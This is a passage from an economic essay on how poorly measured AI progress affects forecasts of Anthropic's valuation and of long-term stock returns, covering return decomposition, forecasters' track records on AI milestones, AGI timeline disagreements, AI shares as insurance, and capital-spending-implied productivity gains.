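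The argument is weaker over longer periods, and nearly all of Anthropic's value lies in the distant future. According to Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, the offering relied on revenue reaching $190-200 billion in 2028, two years after the offering. If Cape Fear's higher figure for next year is right, Anthropic will reach that level about a year early. If the lower figure is right, revenue would have to rise about 2.4-fold in 2028 to get there. Past revenue can't show which path the company is on, because Anthropic has only a few quarters of sales on this scale. It would help to have evidence about whether the next model can do work that the current one can't.

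We can roughly estimate how much an investor would gain from better measurement. Cape Fear calculates that a buyer at a price of $2 trillion would earn 2.2–4.5% a year over ten years in the slow case and 11.4–13.9% in the fast one, compared with about 5% on a Treasury bond. If the two cases are equally likely, buying the shares earns about 8% a year on average. An investor who knew which case was coming would buy the shares in the fast case and the bond in the slow one, earning about 8.8% a year on average. The extra 0.8 points a year would matter to a pension fund, but they are small compared with the nine-point gap between the two outcomes.

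The estimate assumes the investor learns the answer before everyone else and can then choose freely. Anthropic and its lenders have less freedom. A shareholder disappointed by the next model can sell the same day, but Anthropic will still owe most of the $448 billion due by 2030.

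## What does poor measurement do to forecasts of long-term returns?

A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies loses little if it misjudges Anthropic. A mistake about the return on shares in general matters much more, because that figure determines how much the fund's members have to save. An investment of $100,000 grows over 30 years to $432,000 at 5% a year and $574,000 at 6%, so a fund that plans on 6% and earns 5% will have only about three quarters of the money it expected.

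### Three sources of return

Over long periods, the yearly return on shares is roughly

return = income yield + growth in payouts per share + change in valuation.

The income yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price, and the valuation is the price as a multiple of dividends. When companies buy back their own shares, they divide the same payouts among fewer shares, so buybacks appear in the formula as growth.

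Of the three components of long-term stock returns (income yield, growth in payouts and change in valuation), investors know only the income yield in advance. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts it at 1.06% in May 2026 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Growth in payouts depends on what AI can do, how quickly companies adopt it and who keeps the profits. The valuation in 30 years will depend on what investors then expect of later decades. If the valuation multiple halves, the annual return is about 2.3 percentage points lower over 30 years, or 6.7 points lower over ten.

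Because the yield is so low, most of the return has to come from growth. Wachter and Wachter use this to estimate how much growth investors expect. They assume investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, which is the 2.7% available on an inflation-protected 30-year government bond plus about 5% for the risk of owning shares. If the valuation stays the same, payouts per share must then grow by about 7% a year.

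That estimate depends heavily on the 5% reward for risk, which nobody can observe directly. If investors accept 3%, payouts per share need to grow by only about 4.6% a year. If companies also retire 1.5% of their shares each year, total payouts need to grow by only about 3%. The same share prices therefore fit either an expected AI boom or fairly ordinary growth with a small reward for risk.

### Who gets the growth?

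Faster growth doesn't raise investors' returns if the price they paid already assumed it. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors want a 6% return. If they expect payouts to grow by 2% a year, the share is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or $25. If they expect 4%, it is worth $50. Someone who pays $50 and gets 3% growth has overpaid, because at that rate the share is worth only about 33 times next year's payout. If the valuation gradually falls to that multiple over 30 years, the buyer earns about 4% a year, compared with 6% for someone who pays $25 and gets the expected 2% growth.

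Past data show no sign that shareholders do better in fast-growing countries. *Economic growth and equity returns* (Ritter, 2005) compared growth in income per head with inflation-adjusted share returns. Marginal Revolution's *Growth and Stocks Seem Unrelated* (2005) reports the results.

| Countries | Period | Correlation between growth and returns |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1900–2002 | −0.37 |
| 19 | 1970–2002 | −0.08 |
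| 13 others | 1988–2002 | 0.02 |

If growth and returns were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation as strong as −0.37 among 16 countries about 16% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that growth harms shareholders. *Emerging Markets Returns*, a later study that Ritter co-wrote, covered 36 markets over periods of 32 to 120 years and again found that economic growth was no guide to returns. Growth in earnings and dividends per share was a good guide, so economic growth is a poor one because it often doesn't reach existing shareholders.

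Dividends per share can grow more slowly than the economy, partly because new companies use much of the additional capital and labour. Investors who own only the old companies get none of the new companies' profits. William Bernstein and Robert Arnott estimated in 2003 that new companies and new shares had kept growth in dividends per share about two percentage points a year below economic growth.

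Ritter argues that better technology raises profits only if companies have lasting monopolies, which he considers rare. Otherwise, competition passes the gains to customers and workers. In a 2012 abstract reproduced by The Evidence-Based Investor, he added that investors apparently overpay for the growth they expect.

American railways illustrate both problems. According to Wachter and Wachter, US output per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or about 1.7% a year. Railways contributed to that growth, but much of the benefit went to the people who used them. The average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile fell by about 60% between 1870 and 1900, a larger fall than in prices generally. Competing companies also built more track than the traffic could pay for, and after the panic of 1893, companies in receivership owned about a quarter of the country's track. Someone who had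 correctly predicted what railways would do for the economy could still have lost money on railway shares.

Governments may also take a larger share of profits. If the tax rate on profits rose from 21% to 35%, after-tax profits would fall by 18%. Spread over 30 years, that would lower the annual return by about 0.65 percentage points.

Growth from AI could differ from the growth Ritter studied. He compared countries, and large companies earn much of their profit abroad, so growth at home is a weak measure of their opportunities. AI might raise growth in most countries at once, and it might also shift income from workers to the owners of capital. The median economist surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expected workers' share of American output to fall from 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050 if AI advances rapidly. Capital's share would then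 rise from 45% to 55%, adding about 0.85 points a year to the growth of capital income. That is less than half of the two points that Bernstein and Arnott estimated shareholders had been losing.

### How well have people forecast AI progress?

Any forecast of AI-driven growth depends on a view of what AI will be able to do, which forecasters have often underestimated. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then happened.

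| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because one underestimate of language models could have caused all four misses. The participants overestimated progress in carbon capture and in making cheap hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of the existing trend. Their accuracy was also unrelated to their views of long-term risks, so a good three-year record helps little in deciding whose forecasts for 2050 to believe.

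AI has continued to outpace forecasts since then. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got a perfect score at the olympiad in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel, and in late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the improvement was smaller than it looks in percentages.

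Another survey went out of date while people were still answering it. It opened on 20 April 2026 and asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, more than twice the record at the time. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also covers a much harder achievement. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mills reported that in 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast wasn't wrong, because it covered any date up to 2040, but anyone who had treated 2040 as the expected date would have been 14 years late.

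Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares events with the group's own scenario of very fast progress, *AI 2027*, and finds that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Investors need revenue forecasts more than benchmark forecasts, and revenue can be harder to predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom had worked or studied in AI. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined run-rate revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

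Part of this error came from measurement lag. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have led to about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold, faster than forecast.

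### 2028 or 2050?

The people who run AI companies expect much faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he now expects around 2028. They also cite Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, who said in May that digital intelligence would exceed all human intelligence combined within five years.

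The panel's milestone is harder to reach than Amodei's. It requires a system that customers can buy and that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The milestone's date is the year in which most of the panel will agree that these conditions have been met. The AI geniuses Amodei describes could work inside Anthropic for years without meeting them, and falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date.

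The 2050 date also applies only if the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

Definitions matter even more for narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. That could happen many years before AI outperforms nearly all lawyers and architects, so people who give very different dates for the two milestones may not disagree.

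Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Half of the people in the survey that Epoch reviewed expected machines to do every task, apparently including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This standard is harder than the panel's, yet they expected it to be met about 20 years earlier, so the two groups must hold different beliefs about AI. It is less clear how much of the gap between the panel and the company leaders comes from definitions, because Amodei's milestone is easier. The leaders' dates are worth taking seriously because they have seen unreleased models, but they also need to raise money from investors who find such forecasts attractive.

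A 20-year disagreement about when AI will speed up growth matters far more for long-term returns than a measurement that arrives a few months late. Suppose AI raises growth in payouts from 2.5% a year to 4.5%. An investor's final wealth is about 2% lower if the faster growth starts a year later than expected, and about a third lower if it starts 20 years later. A pension fund therefore loses little from a six-month measurement lag unless the lag also causes it to misjudge the longer trend.

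Better tests would also leave much of the disagreement about the economy unresolved. Karger and colleagues asked economists how the economy would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and how likely each scenario was. The economists' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how soon it would arrive. This assumes they all had similar systems in mind when they read about "rapid" progress, which may not be quite true.

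### Shares as insurance against AI

High prices for AI shares may reflect something other than a forecast of fast growth. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a share's price can rise because investors expect larger payouts or because they value the same payouts more. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, offers a reason for the latter. People who fear that AI will take their income may buy AI shares as insurance. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, designed the argument and had AI agents write most of the paper.

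In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI. If one occurs, total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household, given the risk aversion Chen assumes (γ = 4 in the earlier interest-rate formula). Dividends rise 3.2-fold at AI companies and 1.2-fold at other companies. The household will therefore pay a high price for AI shares, because they pay most when it most needs money.

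| Yearly chance of the advance | AI shares, price as a multiple of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Expensive insurance earns little in years without a disaster. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, these multiples imply that AI shares return about 5.8% in an ordinary year and other shares about 9.7%. A forecaster who took the high price of AI shares as a sign of high returns would rank the two in the wrong order.

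AI shares may not pay out when people need the insurance. Chen calls them only a partial hedge because the biggest winners could be private companies, or companies that don't exist yet. The shares also can't benefit anyone after human extinction, so the highest multiple in the table would fall from 26.5 to 20.5 if one advance in five led to extinction. The people most afraid of losing their jobs may also own few shares, in which case their fears would have little effect on prices.

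There is little evidence that investors buy AI shares for this reason. Chen's paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain that just as well. Stock market listings may provide a better test. In the model, AI shares are expensive partly because households can't buy private stakes in AI developers. Households have been able to buy Anthropic's shares since the company listed on 19 November 2026, so some of that premium should disappear, and more should go if other developers list too.

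### What capital spending implies

Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they forecast about $755 billion for 2026. The total may reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, though none of the companies has confirmed that estimate. Spending on this scale makes sense only if the companies expect their equipment to become much more productive.

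The calculation assumes that a quarter of the equipment wears out every year, so $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. If AI makes the sector m times as productive, the companies will want m times as much equipment. They already have three quarters of the old stock, so they buy the rest in the first year and then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three. Total spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is then

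620 × (m − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m = 2,452,

which gives an m of about 2.7. Because AI is a small part of the economy, this boom alone would raise American output by only about 5% by 2030. That is still far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.7% over ten years.

To allow for further advances, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more boom would bring the total gain in output to about 20%, and two more to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty and did not derive it from spending, so the spending data support the 5% figure much better than the 58%.

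Even the 5% figure depends on what managers believe, and they can't measure future AI any better than other people can. Each company may also be investing as if it will win, in a market with room for only some of them, in which case total spending exceeds what any consistent forecast would justify. *Massive AI spending*, by the asset manager Acadian, notes that American telecoms companies raised their investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Several of them, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, later went bankrupt. Their managers correctly expected the internet to grow enormously but misjudged who would profit from it. Acadian also cites research that found lower share returns after peaks in corporate investment.

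The two models lead to opposite conclusions about returns. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a boom makes the typical investor richer, so shares pay the most when that investor has the least need for extra money, and investors demand a higher return to hold them. In that model, the extra return on shares over safe assets would rise by about three percentage points if AI came to dominate the economy. In Chen's model, a boom makes the typical investor poorer, so investors accept a lower return on AI shares. Two forecasters could therefore agree exactly on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still predict different returns because they disagree about who will benefit.

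### A range of returns

Large investment firms have to forecast long-term returns even though AI progress is poorly measured. Vanguard's outlook for 2026 was optimistic about AI's effect on the economy, but projected that US shares would return only about 4–5% a year over the next five to ten years. Vanguard thought that technology shares already reflected very high profit expectations and that investors underestimate competition from new companies. J.P. Morgan Asset Management assumed 6.7% a year for large American companies over 10 to 15 years. After ten years, an investment that earns 6.7% a year is worth 23% more than one that earns 4.5%, the middle of Vanguard's range.

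AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) takes high long-term bond yields as a sign that the market expects lasting productivity gains from AI, but says it is unclear how large those gains are likely to be. This caution is sensible, especially since deficits and inflation could also explain the yields.

Economists' forecasts cover a wide range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2050, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid case, economists see an 80% chance of growth between 1% and 7%. Over 25 years, an economy would grow to 1.3 times its original size at 1% a year and 5.4 times at 7%.

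The table applies the return formula to four possible inflation-adjusted outcomes for American shares over 30 years. It starts from the S&P 500's yield of about 1.1%. If the valuation halves, the average yield is higher because later dividends buy more shares.

| Outcome | Average yield | Growth in payouts per share | Change in valuation | Yearly return | $100,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
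| AI's gains go to others, valuation halves | 1.5% | 1.5% | −2.3% | 0.7% | $123,000 |
| Ordinary growth, valuation holds | 1.1% | 2.5% | 0 | 3.6% | $289,000 |
| AI raises payouts, valuation halves | 1.5% | 4.5% | −2.3% | 3.7% | $297,000 |
| Payouts grow as Wachter and Wachter infer, valuation holds | 1.1% | 7.0% | 0 | 8.1% | $1,035,000 |

Investors who overpay for an AI boom earn almost the same return as they would from ordinary growth at a steady valuation. A perfect forecast of AI capability could help a fund predict growth, but the fund would still have to predict who gets the profits and what investors will pay for shares in 30 years.

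If the four outcomes are equally likely, the average return is about 4% a year, which would turn $100,000 into about $324,000. A saver who planned on that amount would fall short in three cases out of four, because the last row raises the average so much. The probabilities are a matter of judgement, and a fund that publishes only the 4% hides that judgement from its members. A fund that uses the whole table can choose a contribution that would be acceptable to its members if the second or third row came true, and decide in advance how much to raise it if the first row starts to look likely.
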